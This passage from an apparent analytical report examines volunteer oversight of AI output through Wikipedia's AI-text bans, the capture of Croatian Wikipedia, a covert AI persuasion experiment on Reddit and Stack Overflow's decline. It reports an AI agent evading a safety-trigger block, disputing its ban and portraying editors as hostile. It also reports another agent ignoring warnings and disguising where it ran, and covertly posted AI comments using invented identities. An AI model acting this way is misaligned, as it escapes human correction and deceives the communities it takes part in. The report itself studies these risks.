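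Rejecting a very bad article takes much less work than these figures suggest. If nearly every citation fails, a reviewer will usually find a bad one on the first check. If half of them fail, finding one takes about two checks on average. But if only one of the 20 citations is wrong, finding it takes an average of 10 or 11 checks, and approving an article with confidence always takes all 20. So a more accurate chatbot would do less damage per article, but each remaining error would take more checks to find.

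The same was true of false claims people wrote by hand, but those took some effort to write. Ross pointed out that an article promoting a person or product in Wikipedia's neutral style once took real work, and that AI "lets you do things at a much higher scale". Obscure articles have become targets too, because chatbots quickly pick up new Wikipedia edits and repeat them to users.

Wikipedia's editors can remove AI text as quickly as they can undo vandalism. Deciding whether to remove it takes more work, and Wikipedia's later rules save labour mainly by making that decision unnecessary.

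### The ban and presumptive removal

On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia adopted a short guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). People could still add AI text to existing articles. Over the following months, more and more reports to administrators involved language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to a quotation in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

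Editors accepted a much broader rule on 20 March 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. The new text of *Writing articles with large language models* forbids editors from using a language model to create or reword any part of an article, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of them after review, "provided the LLM doesn't introduce content of its own". Within a week the wording had narrowed from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

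Editors may also use AI to translate articles from other language editions. They must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is correct and must check the original article's sources, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Each language edition makes its own rules. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reported that Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026. But policies have developed unevenly across editions, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia.

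The English edition's later guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, covers people who have already added a lot of AI text. Once editors establish that someone has a history of AI use, they may assume that a series of that person's contributions breaks the rules and undo them "without review". If the person is the only significant author of a page, editors can attach a deletion notice to it. An uninvolved administrator then deletes the page after five days unless somebody removes the notice.

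Editors can do this only if the person

- is under a block for AI use and has had time to appeal,
- has become inactive,
- has admitted using AI and agreed to the cleanup, or
- is the subject of a noticeboard discussion that agreed on removal.

The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text if they first closely review all of it and its sources and take responsibility for the result.

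These rules have shifted the burden of proof a long way toward whoever wants to keep the text. Under G15, an editor has to point to specific signs on the page. Under the ban, an editor only has to show that a language model wrote the text, even if nobody has found a false sentence in it. Presumptive removal requires evidence about the person and the period, but not about each edit. In the example above, whoever wants to keep the five articles would have to do the eight hours of checking, and if nobody does, the articles are removed.

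Wiki Education handles its own students in much the same way. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that when Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the student to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph that supports it. The text can return if the student does so.

Wikipedia also tries to stop some AI text before anyone submits it. 林 reports that since 24 September 2026, its visual editor has warned anyone who pastes a long enough passage containing hidden information showing that it came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The person can remove the passage or keep it and give a reason. The warning can't catch text that has lost this hidden information.

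### False accusations

Rules based on who or what wrote a text can punish people whose writing merely resembles a chatbot's. The AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90% of the time when judging whether AI generated an article, while people who rarely used them did only slightly better than chance. According to the guide, this means an expert who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably accused one editor falsely.

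This holds only if about half of the pages the expert looks at are AI-written. If only 5% were, and the expert was right 90% of the time about both kinds, then among 1,000 pages the expert would correctly tag 45 of the 50 AI-written ones and wrongly tag 95 of the 950 human-written ones. About two-thirds of the tags would be false. Volunteers avoid some of this by searching for typical phrases first, so the pages they judge are more likely to be AI-written. But a patroller who judged every new article the same way would make more false accusations than correct ones.

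Detectors have the same problem to a smaller degree. In the 2024 study, nearly a fifth of GPTZero's flags on new articles were probably false, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Pangram appears to do better, since it flagged nothing that Wiki Education's students had written before ChatGPT, but it made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines. Old essays are also an easier test than current ones, because many students now write with tools such as Grammarly and may not know how much of their text came from a language model.

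Some editors are flagged for AI text that someone else added. Students, for example, have set off Pangram by copying a section from an existing article to work on when that section already contained AI text.

According to Ross, students who get even a polite warning feel accused of cheating and become defensive, and they still don't learn what was wrong with the text. The ban offers some protection, since editors need more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions against a person. Presumptive removal offers less, because it can apply to inactive people, who are unlikely to be around to defend the edits they wrote themselves.

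### Translations that introduced errors

Translation looks like one of the safer uses of AI, because the facts and citations are already in the original article. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people monthly stipends to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*.

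Editors noticed that some translations contained errors that the originals did not. For example, a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu found that the page didn't mention the family. To avoid relying on hand-picked cases, Lebleu also checked the first few translations on the project's list. Some had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and an article on the 1879 French Senate election had added paragraphs whose sources were about unrelated subjects.

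Editors set penalties for individual translators rather than banning the project. A translator who received four justified warnings about failed verification within six months would be blocked after the next example. Editors could then presumptively delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing took responsibility for it.

Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, told 404 Media that its translators are paid by the hour with no fixed quota, and that its process already included human review. These errors were published even though that review was supposed to happen first. The association has since told translators to run each finished draft through a second language model that compares it with the original. Zimmermann described the first results as highly effective. This check suits translation unusually well because a translation has an original text it is supposed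 to match.

### An AI agent that wrote about scalable oversight

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist started editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The account belonged to an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. The agent's articles included "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", according to its blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

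The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. Volunteers who patrol new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and raised the issue on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an AI and added a note to its user page accepting responsibility for checking its content. The rule against generating new articles from scratch was already in force. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, which silenced the agent, and another blocked the account.

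Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked there what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The Wikipedian reports evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in the meantime. The agent then posted a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, objected to the word "clanker", and described the string as interference with a contributor's participation. After editors removed its access to the talk page as well, the agent published blog posts that called the block fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned the agent as hostile.

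The patrol succeeded in catching this agent within days, but it was an easy case because the agent wrote in a recognisable style and admitted what it was when challenged. Rules against high-speed automated editing would not have caught it, since it edited at a human pace. Agents that nobody has noticed don't appear in the record. On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used residential internet connections that disguised where it was running.

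The complaint took up more of the editors' time than the articles did. An agent can produce objections and appeals as easily as articles, and volunteers who feel obliged to answer each one could lose patience long before the operator can no longer afford to run the agent. Lebleu, who proposed the March ban, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

### Oversight or refusal to review?

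Under its rules, Wikipedia mostly refuses to review AI text. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia that had millions of articles before chatbots existed and can wait for a person to write the next one. An organisation that supervises a chatbot or an agent can't do the same, because it is trying to use the AI's output. It also already knows that a machine wrote the output, so the volunteers' skill at recognising machine prose would be of little use to it.

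Volunteers seem to have done much worse at telling whether a plausible claim is supported, which is the task that does carry over to overseeing AI outputs. Wiki Education's staff wrote that most of the edits they reverted had looked acceptable at first glance. Some of the flagged articles had presumably been online for a year or more before the staff checked them. Some volunteers removed deletion notices that the staff had placed on articles full of invented content. Nobody counted the bad articles that volunteers had already repaired, so the volunteers' detection rate is unknown.

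Wiki Education's staff had better results. In the autumn of 2025, only 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the roughly 25% that the organization had expected from earlier trends. But this required paid employees, direct contact with every student and a commercial detector, Pangram. Wiki Education also has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

The ban is still, in a sense, a form of oversight. Editors sampled language models' output, concluded that the models were too unreliable for the job, and withdrew permission to use them for it. That takes far less work than checking every article. If two-thirds of AI-written articles fail verification, three chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. Lebleu did roughly this kind of audit by checking the first few translations on a list, and that was enough to change how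 editors treated the whole project.

A verdict of this kind goes out of date as the models improve, and a community that removes AI text unread won't easily notice when that happens. Wiki Education's demand for a supporting quotation avoids this problem, because text that passes the check can stay. It also saves reviewers time. Searching a source for an exact quotation might take 30 seconds instead of five minutes, so an article with 20 citations would take ten minutes to check instead of 100, provided the reviewer can access the sources.

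## Communities manipulated from inside: Croatian Wikipedia and a Reddit experiment

English Wikipedia's editors could ban AI text because volunteers there make their own rules, but this also lets a determined minority try to take over the rule-making. On Croatian Wikipedia, a small group of administrators succeeded and kept control for about a decade. Researchers manipulated Reddit, a website of many separate discussion forums, in a different way, by posing as ordinary members and posting AI-written comments for four months.

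### How a small group ran Croatian Wikipedia

Each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions chooses its own administrators, who can block accounts. "Bureaucrats" appoint and remove administrators. "Checkusers" can see technical data such as users' internet addresses, which helps them detect when one person is running several accounts.

In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an assessment of the Croatian edition by an anonymous outside expert. A small group had controlled the edition from 2011 to 2020. They were apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to a passage quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. One of their articles claimed that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans. Between 2017 and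 2020, another described Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime during the Second World War, as a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people, including Croatian and Serbian editors, to find out how the group got its power. The edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new leaders was "practically the only active bureaucrat", so nobody could become an administrator without that person's approval. Another leader installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data to try to clear him. The group settled its positions in private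 chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented them on the site as a consensus.

The group also used fake accounts, which Wikipedians call sockpuppets, to rig elections for administrators. A volunteer who took part in the case against Kubura, the administrator who led the group, said Kubura had an "army of socks" (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*). The group had chosen the checkusers, the users who would normally have investigated these accounts.

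Administrators of Croatian Wikipedia reverted, blocked and banned editors who disagreed with them, and many editors left. Administrators blocked one editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias, saying that this broke a policy against hate speech. Another editor told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators had monitored their edits on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted them over technicalities of language or style. Targeted editors had little recourse, because the edition had no written policy on blocking and its page about administrators gave no procedure for removing them.

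The delay came despite repeated warnings. Editors had complained since about 2007, the Croatian press had covered the problem since 2010, and in 2013 a Facebook page began exposing the worst articles. That year volunteers also appealed to the wider Wikipedia community on Meta-Wiki, where editors from all editions discuss common problems. Kubura kept his position for another seven years. In November 2020, the community banned him from every edition after a discussion on Meta-Wiki, and other members of the group lost their administrator rights around the same time.

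The Foundation's assessment came after the ban. Its author called the earlier failure of these discussions a "significant weakness" in how the global community and the Foundation governed Wikipedia. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". The author recommended that the Croatian edition rebuild its local institutions, choose administrators jointly with its sister editions and consider merging with them.

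### Why the Serbian edition fared better for a time

The idea of merging the language editions comes from the assessment's explanation of the takeover. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are mutually intelligible, but in 2003 their speakers began to leave a shared Serbo-Croatian edition for separate ones. The split let editors sort themselves by political outlook, so each new edition lost some of the people who would have objected to a nationalist article.

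This can't be the whole explanation, because the Serbian edition split off too and nobody captured it in the same way. Kharazian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the two editions distributed power. A founder of the Serbian edition said that at first anyone who kept editing for a month became an administrator, and anyone who kept editing for two became a bureaucrat. This gave power to many people who disagreed with one another. The edition also adopted rules for removing administrators and required voters in administrator elections to have had an active account for at least three months.

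On this account, opposing factions protected the Serbian edition. One editor described its community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. From 2016, the Croatian edition averaged 181 active editors a month, compared with 318 on the Serbian one. Even 181 should have been plenty to notice that an article misdescribed a concentration camp, but a crowd loses much of its value as a check when its leaders expel the people most likely to disagree.

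The comparison involves only two editions and a few interviews, and some of the least flattering details about the Croatian leaders come from a founder of the rival Serbian edition. Recent events also make the Serbian edition look less healthy. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects, and that three other administrators then gave up their powers. The Foundation didn't explain the bans. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist bias, but an experienced editor said the six held different political views and didn't seem to be acting together.

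Chinese Wikipedia may have had a takeover similar to the Croatian one. In September 2021 the Foundation banned seven users and removed administrator rights from 12 more over what it called "community capture", as The Signpost's *News and notes* (2021) reported. It accused an unrecognised group of mainland Chinese editors of privately organising votes in administrator elections. The group rejected this and compared the claim to conspiracy theories about rigged American elections, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). Real people with one account each could have done what the Foundation alleged.

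### Scots Wikipedia and the problem of neglect

Scots Wikipedia had bad articles for years even though no group had taken it over. In August 2020 it became widely known that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots, a language closely related to English, had written more than 20,000 of its articles. They were mostly English with a few Scottish-looking words and spellings. The teenager seems to have meant well and apologised. Robert McColl Millar, a linguist at the University of Aberdeen, told the technology magazine Verdict it was a pity that the teenager had relied on print and online sources, some of them dubious, instead of asking native speakers.

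Few people who could judge the writing were reading it. A journalist had mocked the site's Scots in 2014, and one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the edition, thinking it was a practical joke, but neither led to the articles being fixed. Once the story reached the press, Scots speakers and other Wikipedians reviewed the articles and deleted most of the teenager's. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. In late November 2026 it had only three administrators for 34,000 articles.

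Neglect and capture can produce equally bad articles, but they need different remedies. The Scots edition lacked competent reviewers, and when some arrived, nobody stopped them from fixing it. In the Croatian edition, competent reviewers recognised the falsehoods, but the administrators overruled them. Adding reviewers helps with neglect because it raises n in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. It does little about capture, because reviewers already detect the errors and the administrators can block the newcomers too.

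A neglected community and a captured one may both look successful to an outsider who counts complaints. If an AI company's volunteer reviewers report no faults, the company can't tell from this alone whether the system is working well, nobody is checking, or somebody has driven out the people who complain. A better test is to submit a valid correction and see whether it lasts. It will probably stay in a neglected community, but somebody will probably undo it in a captured one.

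### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, extensive rules and active moderators, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how researchers at the University of Zurich joined these debates from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 to test how persuasive a language model could be. The model wrote every comment. The researchers read each one before posting it to check that it wasn't harmful, but they did not reveal that it was AI-generated.

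The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, which cites a draft of the researchers' paper. A later analysis, *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), covers 1,532 of them. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

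The AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. This probably overstates how much better the model argued. An invented trauma counsellor has an authority that an honest commenter usually lacks, and critics later objected that the researchers had profiled people's demographics without their consent. The forum's own measure of persuasion is also generous. Members award a "delta" to comments that change their view, but a delta may reflect admiration for a clever argument more than a lasting change of mind, and it doesn't show that the argument was correct.

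The forum's large, argumentative membership doesn't seem to have noticed the operation in four months, which is the more worrying result for oversight. According to Ho (2025), the moderators learned of it when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step" in the study. The experiment was over before anyone objected. Some members may have suspected individual comments, but nobody has published a count of how many they reported.

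The accounts' behaviour probably showed few signs of AI. Seventeen hundred comments in four months is about 14 a day. If the researchers used three dozen accounts, each posted about once every two or three days, which is normal for a keen human member. Wikipedia's patrollers had caught some AI text because it arrived suspiciously fast or contained fake citations. On Reddit, the researchers read every comment before it was posted, and personal stories have no citations to check.

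The moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025, and the reaction was furious. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. Critics objected that nobody had consented to take part and that the researchers had lied to people about painful subjects. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that the study had harmed the forum because members who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking the discussion seriously. Reddit condemned the experiment and began issuing "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion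 Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended their decision. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It refused the moderators' request to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important.

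The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. The defence is partly right, because a downloaded copy can't show whether a live community would notice an intruder. But the researchers didn't necessarily have to deceive everyone. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They might have agreed to an unannounced test, as companies do when they let security testers try to break in, and set limits that would probably have ruled out posing as a rape victim.

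### When accounts no longer need people

The leaders of the Croatian Wikipedia takeover had to find like-minded people or run extra accounts by hand, which limited how many participants they could add. With a language model, one operator can do much less work to run many accounts, each with its own personality and history.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of coordinated groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt to how people respond. They also cite evidence that language models can cheaply write falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans. Their paper is a forecast about malicious use, and they say the eventual impact is "not predetermined". David Rand, a co-author, had worried in 2021 that too few people would take part in crowd fact-checking,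 but high participation is no longer reassuring by itself when machines can also take part.

A minority of fake accounts can undermine a majority vote. Under Condorcet's theorem, 101 independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. On average, about 61 vote correctly and 40 incorrectly. The Zurich team had at least 20 accounts. If 20 fake accounts joined this vote and all chose the wrong answer, they would cancel the difference, and the majority would be right only about half the time, even though five-sixths of the voters were honest. With 30 fake accounts, it would be right about 16% of the time.

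The number of fake accounts an attacker needs grows in proportion to the crowd. With 1,001 honest reviewers, it is about 200. That would be a serious obstacle if each account took a person's time, but a much smaller one if each needed only computing power. Fake accounts are most dangerous on difficult questions, because a vote would be harder to swing when the honest reviewers nearly all agree. Difficult questions are also the ones on which an AI's developers would most want a human opinion.

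Besides voting themselves, fake members can influence how real members vote, as the Reddit accounts did through argument. This might happen without a human attacker if developers train an AI system to win approval and it takes part in the community that judges it.

### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

Real people may also fail to provide separate judgements. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the submitted text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment site, said they had used one to help answer open-ended questions.

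These figures come from paid workers, who have more reason than volunteers to cut corners, and from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves more effort than it would for someone clicking on a rating. But chatbots have many more users now than in 2023, and checking a difficult answer properly takes at least as much work as writing a summary. A fair number of volunteers would probably ask a chatbot, perhaps believing that this makes them more careful.

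If reviewers who consult a chatbot all use the same one, its verdict can determine the crowd's without anyone intending it. Suppose that 34 of the 101 reviewers copy one chatbot's verdict and the other 67 judge for themselves. When the chatbot is right, the majority is almost certain to be right. When it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 67 reviewers must be right to outvote it, which happens about once in 200 times. The crowd is therefore right almost exactly as often as the chatbot. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the copying lowers the crowd's accuracy from 98% to 80%, even though the chatbot is more accurate than the individual reviewers who copy it.

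This is worst if the chatbot is the system under review or a closely related model, because it would tend to approve its own mistakes. The result would look like a large human majority, and interviews with the reviewers might show only that most had tried to be helpful. The size of a crowd therefore proves little unless its members are separate people who use their own judgement.

### What the defences cost

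The simplest defence is to require a track record, like the Serbian edition's rule that voters must have had an active account for three months. This stops someone from voting with a hundred accounts created the day before. It does less against someone willing to wait, because an account that joined r/changemyview at the start of the Zurich experiment could have met a three-month rule before the end. The rule also excludes useful newcomers. The Scots speakers who arrived in August 2020, when their edition most needed them, would have been unable to vote until November.

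Identity checks are stronger. If each reviewer had to prove who they were, running twenty accounts would take twenty willing people or twenty stolen identities. Such checks would have exposed the sockpuppets on Croatian Wikipedia if somebody honest had carried them out, but the real-life friends would have passed. Identity checks also wouldn't stop a verified person from copying from a chatbot.

Records of who reviewers are can put them in danger. The news agency Asian News International asked the Delhi High Court to order the Wikimedia Foundation to reveal the internet addresses of three people who had edited its Wikipedia article. The Signpost reported in 2024 that the community strongly objected, because editors trust the Foundation partly because it protects this privacy. In 2021 editors in Hong Kong believed that a threat from mainland editors to report them to the national security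 police was genuine, and some were reluctant even to let The Signpost quote them. Requiring reviewers to identify themselves would drive away people like these first, although on some subjects they are the reviewers a crowd most needs. A credential that proved somebody was a unique person without revealing their name would reduce the danger, but reviewers would still have to trust whoever issued it.

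Any defence also gives power to the people who enforce it. The group that captured Croatian Wikipedia appointed its checkusers. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators there could easily declare a critic to be a bot. Now that some accounts really are bots, that accusation is more believable and harder for an innocent person to disprove.

Random selection avoids some of these problems because attackers can't choose which questions they vote on. Suppose a community has 2,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake, and reviewers may vote on whatever they like. If 101 honest members vote on a question and all 100 fakes join them, the fakes will almost certainly win. If the community instead picks 101 accounts at random, it gets about five fakes on average, and the majority is right about 93% of the time. This doesn't require knowing who anyone is, but it works only while fake accounts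 make up less than about a sixth of the membership. A community with free and instant registration would therefore still need some barrier to joining.

Random selection also loses people who would have chosen a subject because they know about it. A random panel of Wikipedia editors would have been little use on Scots Wikipedia, since hardly any of them read Scots. Many of the people selected would ignore the invitation, and those with the most time or the strongest opinions would be most likely to accept. One compromise is to let anyone report a fault but have a random panel decide disputed cases. Specialists could still point out faults the panel would have missed, and a coordinated group could waste the panel's time but not easily control its verdicts.

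A crowd can also rely less on who its members are by asking for evidence that others can check. If a reviewer quotes a source passage that contradicts an AI's claim, it hardly matters whether the reviewer is a professor, a sockpuppet or a chatbot, because anyone can look the passage up. Wiki Education requires supporting quotations for this reason. This approach works much better for factual errors and broken code than for questions of taste or harm, where a reviewer may have only an opinion to offer. Someone also still has to look the passages up, which becomes a problem if a hundred fake accounts each submit plausible reports all day.

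## When volunteers leave: Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Defences against fake accounts are little use if honest volunteers stop taking part, which they can do at any time. English Wikipedia began losing active editors in 2007, long before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, the number of new questions per month fell by about 99% in the four years after ChatGPT's release.

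### Why Wikipedia's newcomers stopped staying

The number of registered users who made at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell for years. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, blamed this partly on how editors had responded to the large influx of new users between 2004 and 2007. The editors built tools for rejecting bad edits quickly and wrote stricter rules, which also put off well-meaning newcomers.

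A fall in the quality of newcomers, which would have justified more rejections, can't explain the decline that began in 2007. The researchers and some Wikipedia volunteers judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share acting in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level.

The share of these good-faith newcomers who had an edit from their first session undone rose from 6.1% in the first half of 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months after they started fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it didn't recover.

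The extra rejections can directly account for at most a quarter of the fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. Even if every newcomer whose edit was undone had left at once, the increase in rejections would have lowered that share only from 25.6% to about 22.3%. Most who left had no edit undone in their first session. Some may have had a later edit undone or a new article deleted, or may have given up on the rules. Halfaker and colleagues also found that newcomers became less likely to stay over the years for reasons their measures of rejection didn't capture.

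The tools may have made rejection more discouraging. Huggle, for example, puts suspected vandalism in a queue and lets an editor undo each edit with one click. When newcomers went to an article's talk page to discuss a rejected edit, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 53% for users of Twinkle, a browser add-on, and 56% in 2010 for people who undid edits by hand. Good-faith newcomers were less likely to stay if the person rejecting their edit had used a tool, but this result was barely statistically significant.

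The rules also became harder to change. Editors proposed 217 new policies and guidelines in 2005 and accepted 27 of them, but by 2011 they were proposing only 16 a year. Newer editors' changes to existing rules were more likely to be undone than those of senior editors.

Wikipedia may have needed fewer people once the obvious articles existed. Halfaker and colleagues pointed out, however, that plenty of work remained, since only 0.36% of articles had earned a "good" rating. But it may not have been work that newcomers could do or would enjoy.

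Automation presents a difficult trade-off for anyone who wants to run a volunteer crowd. The ClueBot NG outages suggest that Wikipedia could hardly have managed without it, but some of the tools that sped up reviewing probably also made reviewers harder to replace.

### Fewer visits and fewer recruits

More recently, new registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board. Over the same period, page views fell by 9% while edits rose by 37%. Henner concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work, citing a doubling in "edits per new user". But this figure seems to be total edits divided by new registrations, so it doesn't show how much each remaining editor does.

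Henner says people usually start editing when they read an article, notice an error or a gap, and click "edit". People who get Wikipedia's information from a chatbot never see the article or its edit button. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. In October 2025, the Foundation put the fall in human page views at roughly 8%, according to the Pew Research Center. In its 2026–27 plan, the Foundation says it considers the decline a "structural shift", not a temporary one.

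*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much AI answers contribute to Wikipedia's loss of search visits. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results, by default. Most readers of the German and French editions didn't get them until 2025, so the paper compares about half a million English articles with their German versions before and after May 2024. Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles and 10.8% for the German ones. If the English articles would otherwise have followed the German ones, AI Overviews reduced their search visits by 5.45%. The comparison with French gives 4.82%. The loss amounts to about 100 million visits a month.

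These figures average readers who saw AI Overviews with many who didn't. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers also make up about 40% of search visits and account for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 12% to 14%.

It is less clear whether Wikipedia has lost editors because of any of this yet. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors in most of the language editions it examined. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with those that didn't, and found that edits hardly changed for the similar articles but rose for the others. The number of editors might still fall later if people usually read Wikipedia for years before they edit it. But registrations had been falling since 2016,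 and Henner thinks AI is speeding up a decline that began for other reasons, such as younger people's preference for short fragments over articles.

### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

On Stack Overflow, anyone can ask or answer a programming question. Other users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Upvotes earn the author reputation points, and members with enough points can edit other people's posts or vote to close unsuitable questions. Elected volunteer moderators handle what voting can't settle. Votes record approval, but they are probably a better guide to accuracy here than on most sites, because a programmer can often run the suggested code and see whether it works.

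On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers generated by it. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, summarises the moderators' reasons for the ban, which were that the answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Voting alone might not have solved this. In one experiment Liu describes, users who compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted human ones preferred ChatGPT's about a third of the time, usually for their style.

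The ban then caused a dispute over evidence. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors. It was worried about punishing people who had written their own answers, while many moderators thought they could no longer enforce the ban. They went on strike from June until 2 August, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Both concerns were valid, since detectors do flag human-written answers, and moderators who must prove each case can't keep up with machine-generated ones. An AI company that relied on volunteers would run the same risk of a strike. It couldn't order them back to work, and they would be most likely to walk out when a new kind of output had made their work harder.

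Many of Stack Overflow's sister sites announced similar rules, but signs of AI writing still appeared. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse across 170 of these sites. From the spring of 2023, the words were about 14% more common than the earlier trend predicted. On the third of sites with the fewest edited answers before ChatGPT, they rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words, while on the most edited third they didn't rise. Most of these edits were by authors improving their own answers. The least edited sites also lost more of their activity, with monthly answers roughly halving at the median site. Liu couldn't observe who used AI or which sites had banned it, so the results don't show that careful authors protected a site. They do suggest that it's worth checking a site's earlier editing habits before relying on its volunteers.

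### The fall in questions

Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT, but much more slowly. PPC Land gives these yearly totals:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

Stack Overflow had 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The recent counts aren't exact. PPC Land found 1,076 questions for June 2026, while KIberblick's later count for the same month was 1,705. Both counts leave out deleted questions, and older ones have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

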